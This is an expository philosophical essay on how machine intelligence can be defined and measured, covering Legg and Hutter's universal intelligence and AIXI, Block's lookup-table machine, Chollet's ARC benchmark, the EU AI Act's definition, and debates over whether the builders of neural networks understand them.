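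Agent P always presses "up". It earns 1 in the steady environment and 0 in the alternating one, so it scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125. Agent Q alternates between "up" and "down". It collects every other reward in the steady environment, 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, for a total of 2/3, and earns 1 in the alternating environment. Its score is 1/8 × 2/3 + 1/32 × 1, or about 0.115. P scores slightly higher because it earns the full reward in the environment with the larger weight.

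An agent that learns can beat both. It presses "up" and checks whether it gets a reward. If it does, it must be in the steady environment, and it keeps pressing "up". If it doesn't, it starts to alternate. This agent gets a reward of 1 in each environment and scores 0.156, the highest possible score here.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, does the same for all the environments in E. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), adjusts the weights according to how well each environment fits what has happened so far, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. By definition, no agent has a higher Υ. The rule fits into one equation, but no computer can follow it, because no program can compute K(μ) for every μ. Legg and Hutter add that the calculation would take far too long even if K were computable.

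AIXI is therefore an odd counterexample to the idea that a complete explanation rules out intelligence. If we accept the measure, the most intelligent agent possible follows a rule that fits on one line. But nobody can build AIXI, so it does not show that a short, well-understood program could be highly intelligent in practice.

The measure itself has the same difficulty. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing an agent on a large random sample of environments and weighting the results by the length of each environment's program.

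### What the measure assumes

An obvious complaint is that the formula assumes what it should show, because anyone who defines intelligence as success at earning reward will find that only success matters. Legg and Hutter say openly that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, and that their formula is valid only if the informal definition behind it is reasonable. Searle could accept their mathematics and still reply that they had measured something other than understanding.

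The complaint is correct, but it applies to any definition, since defining a term does not prove that the definition picks out the right thing. Legg and Hutter support their definition in other ways. They drew their informal version from the definitions of psychologists and other experts, and the formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order, with learners above agents that act at random. They also argue that a machine with a very high score would be impressively powerful whatever people called it. That is a good reason to care about the score even if Searle is right, but it does not show that the score measures intelligence.

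Legg and Hutter's weighting also makes a further assumption, that simple environments should count for more. They needed unequal weights of some kind, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. They chose to favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

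Legg and Hutter count an answer as intelligent even if it fails in a particular case, provided it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note for every "Yes". On the thirteenth note, he instead shoots anyone who says "Yes". A dim player who has failed to notice the pattern might say "No" and live, but Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer. They define performance as expected success over many possible worlds, so the result depends on how much weight each world is given.

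*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to relate intelligence to decision-making performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

In the miniature case, the ranking of P and Q depends on the weights. On a different reference machine, the shortest program for the alternating environment might be 4 bits long instead of 5. Its weight would then be 1/16, and Q would score about 0.146 and overtake P, although neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can alter the ranking and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. The learning agent fits that expectation because it does as well as possible in both environments, so it ranks first whatever the weights are. The measure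 is therefore more trustworthy when one agent does better than another in almost every environment than when each does better in different ones.

### Thermostats and Deep Blue

Critics also think that judging by performance counts too many things as intelligent. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle describes his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers, McCarthy's claim that his thermostat has beliefs. Searle says he once asked McCarthy what beliefs it had, and McCarthy replied that it had three, one for too hot, one for too cold and one for just right. The story is a joke, but it illustrates a serious worry that if a thermostat can have beliefs, then saying a computer has beliefs tells us very little about it.

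McCarthy partly answered this objection by ascribing mental qualities one at a time, so a thermostat could have beliefs without having understanding, self-awareness or general intelligence. He also didn't think complexity was enough for a machine to have beliefs, since he found it hard to ascribe any to a car. But his criteria will not persuade Searle, because McCarthy wanted the beliefs people ascribe to a machine to agree with their ideas of what it would believe, and Searle thought a thermostat believes nothing.

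On Legg and Hutter's scale, a thermostat would get a very low score but probably not zero. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. This is no more absurd than a feather having a weight. But the scale doesn't mark where intelligence begins, so people who want a yes or no answer have to choose a threshold on other grounds. A lookup table is a harder case for the performance view than a thermostat, because a large enough one could score highly.

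The measure can also seem too strict. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. They rank it below a simple learning program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whichever action has brought the most reward. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Newell and Simon were more generous, and attributed some measure of intelligent action to programs that handled a single kind of task. The two pairs could agree on every detail of how Deep Blue worked and still rate it differently, because they disagree about how much breadth intelligence requires.

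## The view that the kind of mechanism decides

A table that stored a good reply to every possible input would score well on any measure of performance just by looking things up. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that the mechanism matters. They credit some mechanisms with intelligence and not others, depending on what the mechanism does. Unlike the observers who lost interest in ELIZA once they could follow it, they don't consider a mechanism less intelligent because people understand how it works.

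### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asked readers to imagine every string of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large, clever team keeps only the strings in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To keep the personality consistent, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would have replied.

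The machine has only this list and a simple search routine. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for an hour, whatever the interrogator types.

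Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the pun is there because someone on the team thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Block's claim is much narrower than Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Block denied that the intelligence of every machine belongs to its designers. He thought that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed. By that standard, Samuel's checkers program is a better candidate for having its own intelligence than the table, since nobody wrote down the weights it learned.

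Block also did not think a machine had to work like a human being to be intelligent. He imagined Martians who trade with people and write for human journals but process information differently, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing sensible replies but can allow many others.

Block gave two reasons for denying that the table is intelligent, and the second carries more weight. The first is that the table merely echoes its programmers. Block compared it to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play merely echoes theirs. The second is that the table does only the most elementary information processing. Block added in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and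 there were no programmers to echo. He admitted that he could not say much about the richer processing that intelligence needs, but he didn't think he had to, because someone can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) disputed that the table is such a clear case. Programmers often replace a calculation with a table of its results to save time. A routine that doubles a digit, for example, can become a list of ten answers, and another program can make the change automatically. If researchers one day had a computational model of a human mind, the same kind of transformation could in principle turn it into a table for an hour's conversation, without a team of writers. McDermott argued that anyone who credits the model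 with mental states should also credit the table with them, because the table is an optimized version of the same program.

He was right that people tend to judge the trivial search routine and forget what the table contains, much as Searle directed attention to the man in the room and away from the rulebook. But the transformation only guarantees the same answers, and Block argued that the same answers are not enough for intelligence. Something also has to run the model through every possible conversation to fill in the table, so the thinking, if there was any, may have happened then, before the interrogator typed anything.

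### The size of the table

Many people's first response to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Block himself roughly estimated how many strings would have to be considered. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings. He called the figure of 10^15 utterly arbitrary, and a better estimate for English is hard to make.

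The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), chose a task for which the size of the lookup table can be calculated exactly. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to total. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach an entry that gives the total. Each number can take 10^10 values, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms on a common estimate, and Levesque allowed it 10^100. He thought at the time that about 10^20 entries were the most anyone could store, and a book of that size would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

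Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and a few instructions for carrying. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, writes the 5 and keeps the 1. The entry for 1 and 5 is 06, so the person writes 6 and keeps 0. The last lookup gives 01, and the answer is 165. Adding each digit this way takes three lookups. The person does this for twenty digits in each of ten columns, so 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries are enough for any of the 10^200 lists.

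Levesque argued that a person with Book A only looks up sums, but a person who learns Book B can add. He used this example against Searle. Conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers, he reasoned, so no rulebook could produce it by looking up answers, a method that already fails for sums. He therefore thought Searle had given no reason to believe that a person could memorize a working rulebook and still not know Chinese.

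The arithmetic example does not support so strong a conclusion. Levesque made a good case that any feasible way of getting the sums right is a way of adding. But he also accepted that someone who has learned Book B may never have heard of addition and may not know that the marks stand for numbers. Searle could say the same of a person who has memorized the Chinese rulebook, and he would count that ignorance as a failure to understand.

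Book A covers only the sums printed in it, while a small change to Book B would make it work for lists and numbers of any length. That difference separates the two books better than the size of a table does. Levesque described a Book C, which combines a device storing the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 entries in all, with instructions for adding a long list pair by pair. He counted following Book C as adding, in effect with ten billion different digits. Like Book B, it would need only a small change to work for lists and numbers of any length. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, though, a person who used the same device once would not be adding.

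### Size and time as a criterion

If the problem is the table's size, a performance test might exclude anything that large. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Stuart Shieber accepted that Block was right in principle and asked how much the test would need to add. Under his compact conception of intelligence, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

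Shieber argued that a conversation can test for this condition, even though it concerns the inside of the machine. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a stretch of n characters can take roughly 2^n forms, and a table needs an entry for each. He put the storage capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits and, to be safe, rounded it up to 10^200, which is close to 2^670. A table the size of the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

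A machine might still get through one conversation by luck, so Shieber proposed repeating the test. Suppose an examiner tries 1,000 randomly chosen sequences of remarks and the machine replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. If the machine could handle less than half of all possible sequences, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 10^27.

The machine also has to find its answers in time, and signals cannot travel faster than light. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) used this limit to calculate that no table could last longer than about 27 seconds in a Turing test, even if it stored information as densely as he thought physics could conceivably allow. A machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

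In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson put the point in terms of how fast the required resources grow. On Block's figures, every further sentence multiplies the number of strings by 10^15. Computer scientists call a program efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square, in which case doubling the input multiplies them by four. Aaronson observed that a large enough table could pass a test of fixed length, so a sceptic about machines needs to claim that no efficient program could. The resources counted have to include running time as well as size, because a very short program can require an impossible amount of computation, as AIXI does.

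These arguments support the use of performance tests as evidence of intelligence, because an examiner who has questioned a machine for ten minutes can be sure that it is not simply reading its replies from a complete table. But they do not establish that intelligence is nothing more than performance. Block had already considered a proposal, which he credited to Dennett, to count sensible replies as intelligent only if the machine avoids an exponential explosion. He replied that accepting this condition concedes his point, since it concerns how the machine produces the replies. Shieber agreed that the condition concerns the machine's internal workings. Their remaining disagreement is over whether an account of intelligence must be right about machines that cannot exist. Block thought that a claim about what intelligence *is* must be, whereas an examiner only has to judge real machines.

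The criterion also fails to exclude some machines that may not be intelligent. Block imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person's fingers would type. It needs no enormous table, because it solves the same equations repeatedly, but Block suspected that it would not be thinking either. A more realistic machine might combine a modest set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Large tables also work for small enough problems, and chess programs already use them for endgames with few pieces. Shieber's calculation rules out memorizing everything, but he still assumes that a machine which has not memorized everything is intelligent.

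### Knowing and memorizing

Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, published in April 2026, turned the contrast between Levesque's books into a formula. A system's intelligence density is

I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length in bits of its full description, including any stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives almost no help in predicting the other.

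A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01. Long multiplication needs the same table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying, and with those 800 bits it can multiply numbers of any length. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6n/800. That is 0.008 for single digits, slightly lower than the table's, but it rises with the number of digits and reaches 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers.

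For Choi, this growth matters, not the density at any one size. He says a system *knows* a domain if the number of its independent outputs increases without limit while its description stays the same length, and *memorizes* if every new output needs more storage. He calculated the density of a version of Block's machine that stores a reply to every 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Its 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each total about 10^403 bits, so its density is about 1,300/10^403, which is practically zero.

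Choi's criterion also separates systems that a user could not tell apart. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width needs about twice as many components to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays level, and Choi classified it as computing without knowing. He classified a short addition program, which gives the same answers, as knowing addition. He also counted a chess engine as knowing if its rules work on boards of any size. Deep Blue would seem to compute without knowing, because its chips contained a fixed eight-by-eight board.

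This states precisely what is wrong with the table and agrees with Levesque's verdict on his books, but it is less convincing as a definition of intelligence. Choi deliberately left correctness out of the formula, so a system that generalizes without limit scores well even if its answers are wrong. A one-line program that prints back whatever someone types would also qualify, because it never changes and has as many independent outputs as there are things to type. Choi could correctly answer that the program knows only how to copy, but few people would call copying intelligent. Block asked for richer processing as well as the absence of a giant table, and the formula has no term for the richness of processing.

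### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Choi set aside whether a system's rule came from a programmer, training or evolution. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought the origin of a skill was essential. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience and how far the tasks go beyond both.

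Chollet argued that a developer can give a program skill at any fixed task by writing enough rules or supplying enough training data, though the program may be useless for anything new. People put years of intelligent work into chess programs. The programs contain the results of that work, so they have the skill without the ability that produced it, and Chollet therefore credited the skill to the programmers.

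In simplified form, the credit a system earns for mastering a task is

D / (P + E).

P, for priors, is the share of a solution that the system already contained at the start, and E is the relevant information it took in from experience, on the same scale. D, the generalization difficulty, is the share that neither its starting knowledge nor its training supplied. If a programmer writes a complete solution into a system, P is 1 and D is 0, because nothing is left for the system to work out, and it scores 0 however well it performs. Two other systems might each start with a tenth of the solution and, after training, do equally well on cases for which D is 0.5. If E is 0.2 for the first, it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.7. If E is 0.9 for the second, it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. Chollet's full formula averages such ratios over many tasks and courses of training. Like Legg and Hutter's,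 it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

Legg and Hutter also ranked a simple learner above Deep Blue, but for a different reason. On their measure, an agent with ready-made solutions to a million environments gets full marks in all of them, no matter who supplied the solutions, whereas on Chollet's it gets no credit for those environments. Chollet also went further than Block. Deep Blue examined positions that nobody had listed, so it was not a lookup table and did not merely echo its designers. Its chess still shows very little intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the designers supplied both the search method and the knowledge of what to look for.

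Any theory that judges intelligence by a system's history must account for identical systems with different histories. The Lovelace Test gives different results for two identical programs if only one team of designers can explain its program. Chollet's definition avoids this problem if it measures what a system can learn from now on, since two identical systems will learn equally well. The awkward consequence is that if a network has taught itself chess but can learn nothing new once its weights are fixed, it is no more intelligent than a hand-written copy would be, and the credit for its chess skill belongs to the training process.

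### ARC

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be "fill in every closed shape" or "keep only the largest object". The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Almost every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept some tasks secret so that developers could not prepare for them. He designed the tasks to require only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

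An explicit program won the first public contest, held in 2020 on the competition site Kaggle. Its author, Johan Wind, hand-coded a few dozen kinds of grid operation, such as cropping, recolouring and reflecting. The program searched for combinations of these that turned the example inputs into the example outputs. With 100 operations, there are 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 sequences of up to three steps, which a computer can check quickly, but a fourth step adds 100 million more. The program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks.

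Nobody had written the answers to those tasks into Wind's program, so its successes were not echoes in Block's sense. On Chollet's definition, much of the credit still goes to Wind, who chose the operations after studying the public tasks. No other entry did better, but different entries solved different tasks. Chollet and colleagues later reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that the 2020 entries had together solved 49 per cent of the hidden tasks, relying on brute-force search of this kind. They considered this a weakness of the test, because a puzzle meant to require intelligence should not be solvable by a program that tries a million combinations.

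Learned models have since gone far beyond that. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this language model scored 97.5 per cent on the original kind of puzzle, though not on the same hidden tasks as in 2020. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games with no instructions, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that this model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the record of the game so far.

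These results show that learned models can solve puzzles whose rules nobody gave them. But the scores don't measure the models' intelligence by Chollet's definition, because they don't account for experience, the E in his definition. The models trained on vast amounts of text, and the public ARC tasks have been online since 2019. A child who had seen three such puzzles and a model that had seen thousands might get the same score, but their intelligence by this definition would be very different. Similarly, the engineers who designed the extra software may deserve some of the credit for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. Whether a model works out a new rule or matches it to something stored also depends on its internal workings, which researchers have begun to examine directly.

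### Rules written solely by people

European law also distinguishes between mechanisms, although its purpose is to decide which products to regulate. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

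The decisive word in the definition is "infers". The recital covers learning from data, but also approaches that draw conclusions from knowledge or symbols that people have encoded, so a system does not have to learn.

The European Commission tried to clarify this line in its non-binding *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). It excluded from the definition programs that apply established rules of thumb without learning from data, and gave the example of a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function. But it included older expert systems for medical diagnosis, even though people had written their rules too, on the grounds that such systems reason from doctors' knowledge to a conclusion about a particular patient.

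It is hard to see a difference in kind here. A minimax program also starts from rules that people wrote and reaches a conclusion about a position those people had never considered. The Commission could defend the line on practical grounds, since a faulty diagnosis does more harm than a bad chess move, but that difference is in use, not mechanism. Read literally, the guidelines would probably leave Deep Blue outside the Act. They would include Samuel's much weaker checkers program, because it adjusted its own weights using the record of its games.

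## Whether the builders of a system thereby understand it

The AI Act's exclusion for rules defined solely by people fits a program like Deep Blue, whose designers chose its features and could say what they were for. People who train a neural network also specify a lot, including its layout, arithmetic and training objective. Some scientists think anyone who has done this understands the network. Others, including many who build networks for a living, say they don't understand what they have built.

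### The case that builders do understand

Mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues object to extending it to engineered machines, and call the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". In their view, engineers know a network's mechanistic structure because they designed and built it. Engineers also know what the network is for and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they know every layer and every multiplication, that the post office wants to sort letters, and that the right output for a picture of a 7 is "7".

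Guest and colleagues compare networks to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that a student who studies for x hours passes an exam with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − x)).

Five hours give a 50 per cent chance of passing, and seven hours give 88 per cent. Each further hour multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This formula is not mysterious, and a single unit in a neural network can compute the same thing, with a weight of 1 on the hours and an added constant of −5. Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of such units. They suggest that an engineer who understands one already has a mechanistic understanding of many.

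Guest and colleagues do admit one gap in understanding, which is the data that a network has stored or compressed. They compare the network to a database. When a library scans its books and lets readers search them with a query language, a scholar wants to understand the contents of the books, not the old paper or the query language. On this view, networks only store data, as databases do, and as statistical models they can provide nothing but correlations. The quantity of data has changed over the decades. Guest and colleagues give 9,000 data points for 1988, 14 million for the image collection ImageNet in 2018, and practically everything on the internet for 2025.

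Their other main argument is that a network's unexpected behaviour does not prove that its engineers don't understand it, though engineers often cite it as proof. All computing systems sometimes behave in ways that people can neither predict nor control. Physicists understand a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, although they cannot forecast its swings for long. This is a good argument. Turing's machines often surprised him too, but he did not conclude that he didn't understand how they worked.

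Guest and colleagues also say that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these discussions, and that people use the word to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. A company may well profit from the idea that its product is beyond human comprehension. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and plenty of people with nothing to sell make it too.

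### What a mechanistic explanation needs

The standard philosophical account of what it takes to know a mechanism comes from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. They argued in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organized so that they regularly produce a certain change. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Biologists explain the signal by showing how these fit together. If they know that some step must happen but not how, they have what Machamer, Darden and Craver called a sketch of a mechanism.

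*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies this account to neural networks. A mechanistic explanation has to show how causes inside the system produce a behaviour, not just describe a regular pattern in it. Researchers test such an explanation by changing one part at a time and observing the effect. Opening a clock and watching it run is enough to see how it works. A network's parts are just as visible, but it is hard to trace which of them lead from a given input to a given output.

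By this standard, Guest and colleagues are right about the entities and activities, since the builders have a list of every unit and operation. But a mechanism is always the mechanism of a particular behaviour, and the list does not show which parts produce which behaviours.

How much this matters depends on how much detail an explanation should contain. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and David Kaplan argued that a longer description is not automatically a better explanation. They held that explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?", and that a complete answer contains every factor that makes a difference to the contrast, and nothing else. For the chess program that lost its queen, the depth of its search explains why it played B rather than A, but explaining why it took four seconds rather than two probably involves the speed of its processor.

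A file of weights holds the factors for every such contrast, mixed up with millions of numbers that make no difference to it. So the builders of a network have all the material for an explanation but still have to find the explanation in it. Guest and colleagues could reply that this is ordinary scientific work and involves no mystery. That seems right, but the builders have not done that work just by building the network.

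### A bet on a chess game

Critics of Guest and colleagues make the same point in terms of Marr's levels, arguing that the builders know the task and the arithmetic but not the algorithm in between. One reply gives the example of a woman who has bet money on a game against a hand-coded chess engine. She knows that the engine's purpose is to win at chess, and the computer running it is on the desk in front of her, but neither fact helps her win the bet.

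It would help a player to know that the engine looks only three moves ahead, because she could then prepare threats that take four moves to carry out, which the engine's search would miss. If she learned instead that it only repeats moves from memorized positions, she could play something odd early on and wait for it to blunder. If she had the engine's code, she would read it for facts like these, but she could also find them without the code, by testing the engine on positions where a three-move search and a four-move search give different answers.

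Builders know whatever they had to decide in order to build a system. The programmer of a chess engine that looks three moves ahead knows the number because someone had to specify it. People who train a network on chess games supply positions and good moves, but they do not have to decide the procedure, including whether the network memorizes, counts pieces or works out what might happen next, and how far it looks ahead if it looks ahead at all.

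This weakens the argument that engineers understand networks because they "designed and built" them. Engineers designed the layout and the training program, but not the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) claims that networks "aren't built; they're grown". That is a fair description of the weights, but it is too strong for the layout. Similarly, a plant breeder chooses which plants to cross and what to select for, but may know very little about how the new variety resists frost.

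### From one unit to many

Logistic regression is a good test of whether an engineer who understands one unit thereby understands many. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 1 if a switch is on and 0 if it is off. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Its task is to detect whether exactly one switch is on.

No choice of weights will work. When both switches are off, the sum is just b, so b must not be above 0. When only the first is on, w₁ + b must be above 0, and when only the second is on, w₂ + b must be above 0. Adding these two shows that w₁ + w₂ + 2b must also be above 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so the unit will wrongly output 1 when both switches are on. Logistic regression on the same two inputs fails for the same reason, if a probability above one half counts as a yes.

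Three units can do it easily:

- The first outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above 0, which happens when at least one switch is on.
- The second outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above 0, which happens only when both are on.
- The third subtracts the second unit's output and a further 0.5 from the first unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.

The network as a whole detects "at least one, but not both". No single unit does this, and the result depends on how the units are connected. With only three units, anyone who understands a single unit can work this out in a minute, as Guest and colleagues could fairly point out. But the exam formula was easy to interpret partly because its weight applied to hours of study, a named quantity. The third unit here receives the outputs of other units, so its weights mean nothing to a reader who has not yet worked out what those units detect. Nearly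 all the weights in a large network are like this.

Many units together can also do an enormous range of things. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. Networks that run repeatedly on their own output can in principle carry out any algorithm, given enough memory. Similarly, engineers can build all the logic of a computer from a single type of switch, called a NAND gate. Someone who understood that gate perfectly could not tell from that alone whether the computer was playing chess or running a payroll.

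These theorems contradict the claim that what networks are made of limits them to correlations. They do not show that any actual network does more. Training might reach only a small part of what networks can do in principle, and nobody knows how large that part is.

The comparison with databases has a related problem because the same weights hold what a network has stored and determine how it responds. In a searchable library, people design the query language separately from the books, and it works the same way whatever the books contain. A network's responses also depend on more than its training data, since two networks of different sizes can learn from the same chess games and play at different strengths.

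Training data are usually far too large for a network to store whole, so it must also compress them, and any compression follows some method. A chess network might reduce every position to a weighted count of the pieces. This drastic compression would also be an algorithm for judging positions, one that treats any two positions with the same pieces as equally good. When Guest and colleagues grant that people don't understand the data compressed inside a model, they seem to grant most of what their critics mean by not understanding the algorithm.

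### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam argued in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) that a complete account of the smallest parts can be a poor explanation. He described a board with two holes, a square one an inch wide and a round one an inch across. A cubical peg one sixteenth of an inch narrower than the square hole passes through the square hole but not the round one.

Someone could try to explain this by treating the peg and the board as two collections of atoms. A powerful enough computer could use the forces between the atoms to calculate every path the peg might take, and find that some paths lead through the square hole and none through the round one. A much shorter explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg's square face, 15/16 of an inch on each side, measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the one-inch round hole. Putnam thought the atomic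 calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it hides the facts that matter. The short explanation also covers pegs of wood, steel and plastic, which would each need a different atomic calculation.

Elliott Sober objected in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999) that the atomic story does explain why this particular peg got stuck. It is less general but more detailed, and some people have good reasons to want the detail. An engineer using the peg in a furnace, for example, needs to know at what temperature it stops being rigid, which she can't work out from its geometry. Craver and Kaplan's contrasts allow both explanations, since the shape explains why the peg went through one hole rather than the other, and the atoms explain why it stayed rigid rather than bending.

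A trace of a network's arithmetic may well explain a single output. But it explains a pattern poorly, just as a calculation about one wooden peg poorly explains why square pegs in general don't fit round holes. In Putnam's example, a short explanation was available from the start because everyone can see the peg's shape, and this may not be true of networks. The example gives a reason to prefer a higher-level explanation where one exists, but it doesn't show that every complicated system has one.

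### Two black boxes

In a later story, the higher-level explanation exists but is hard to find. Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, imagined two large boxes connected by a copper wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Over billions of trials, scientists find that pressing *a* always makes the red light flash and pressing *b* always makes the green light flash. They want to know what passes along the wire.

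They discover that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. When they alter a string on its way, the amber light nearly always comes on. Inside each box they find an ordinary computer with a huge program, and they can follow any string through box B, step by step, until it turns on a light. But they still cannot say what all the red strings have in common, and they can tell whether a new string is red only by running it through the box.

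Then the two programmers who built the boxes arrive. Each had spent years building a database of facts about the world and a program that draws conclusions from them. Button *a* makes box A choose something it has stored or inferred as true and send it as an English sentence in a standard text code. Button *b* makes it send a falsehood. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true and green for false. It flashes amber if the string is not a proper English sentence, which is the usual result of changing a bit at random.

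With this information, anyone can produce red strings at will, such as "Whales don't fly." The scientists had been unable to do this even with a complete record of every circuit, so they had clearly lacked some knowledge, whatever one chooses to call it. Dennett admitted that "true" is not quite right, since some facts in the databases were out of date and some truths are too long to send. More accurately, red strings are fairly short English sentences that box B treats as true. He accepted that an immensely complicated description purely in terms of bit patterns must also exist, but he thought nobody could use it to explain anything.

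The fable supports the critics on one point, since the scientists knew every step but missed the pattern. On whether builders understand their systems, though, it seems to favour Guest and colleagues. The builders can explain the boxes as soon as they arrive because they wrote the facts and the rules of inference themselves. If box B had been a network trained on labelled sentences, its builder could have said what the lights meant, but not how the box worked. It might have stored a great many sentences, or worked out new ones from a smaller number of facts. People who train networks know the task, as the programmers did, but like the scientists they have to find out how the system does it.

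### Whether a short description exists

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They understood the code and taught it to students, who came to understand it too. But they knew nobody who felt that they grasped how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

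Lillicrap and Kording hold, at least so far, that understanding requires a compact description. They value compactness because someone who understands a short learning procedure can alter it and apply it to new problems, whereas someone who has only the trained weights can do little with them beyond the original task.

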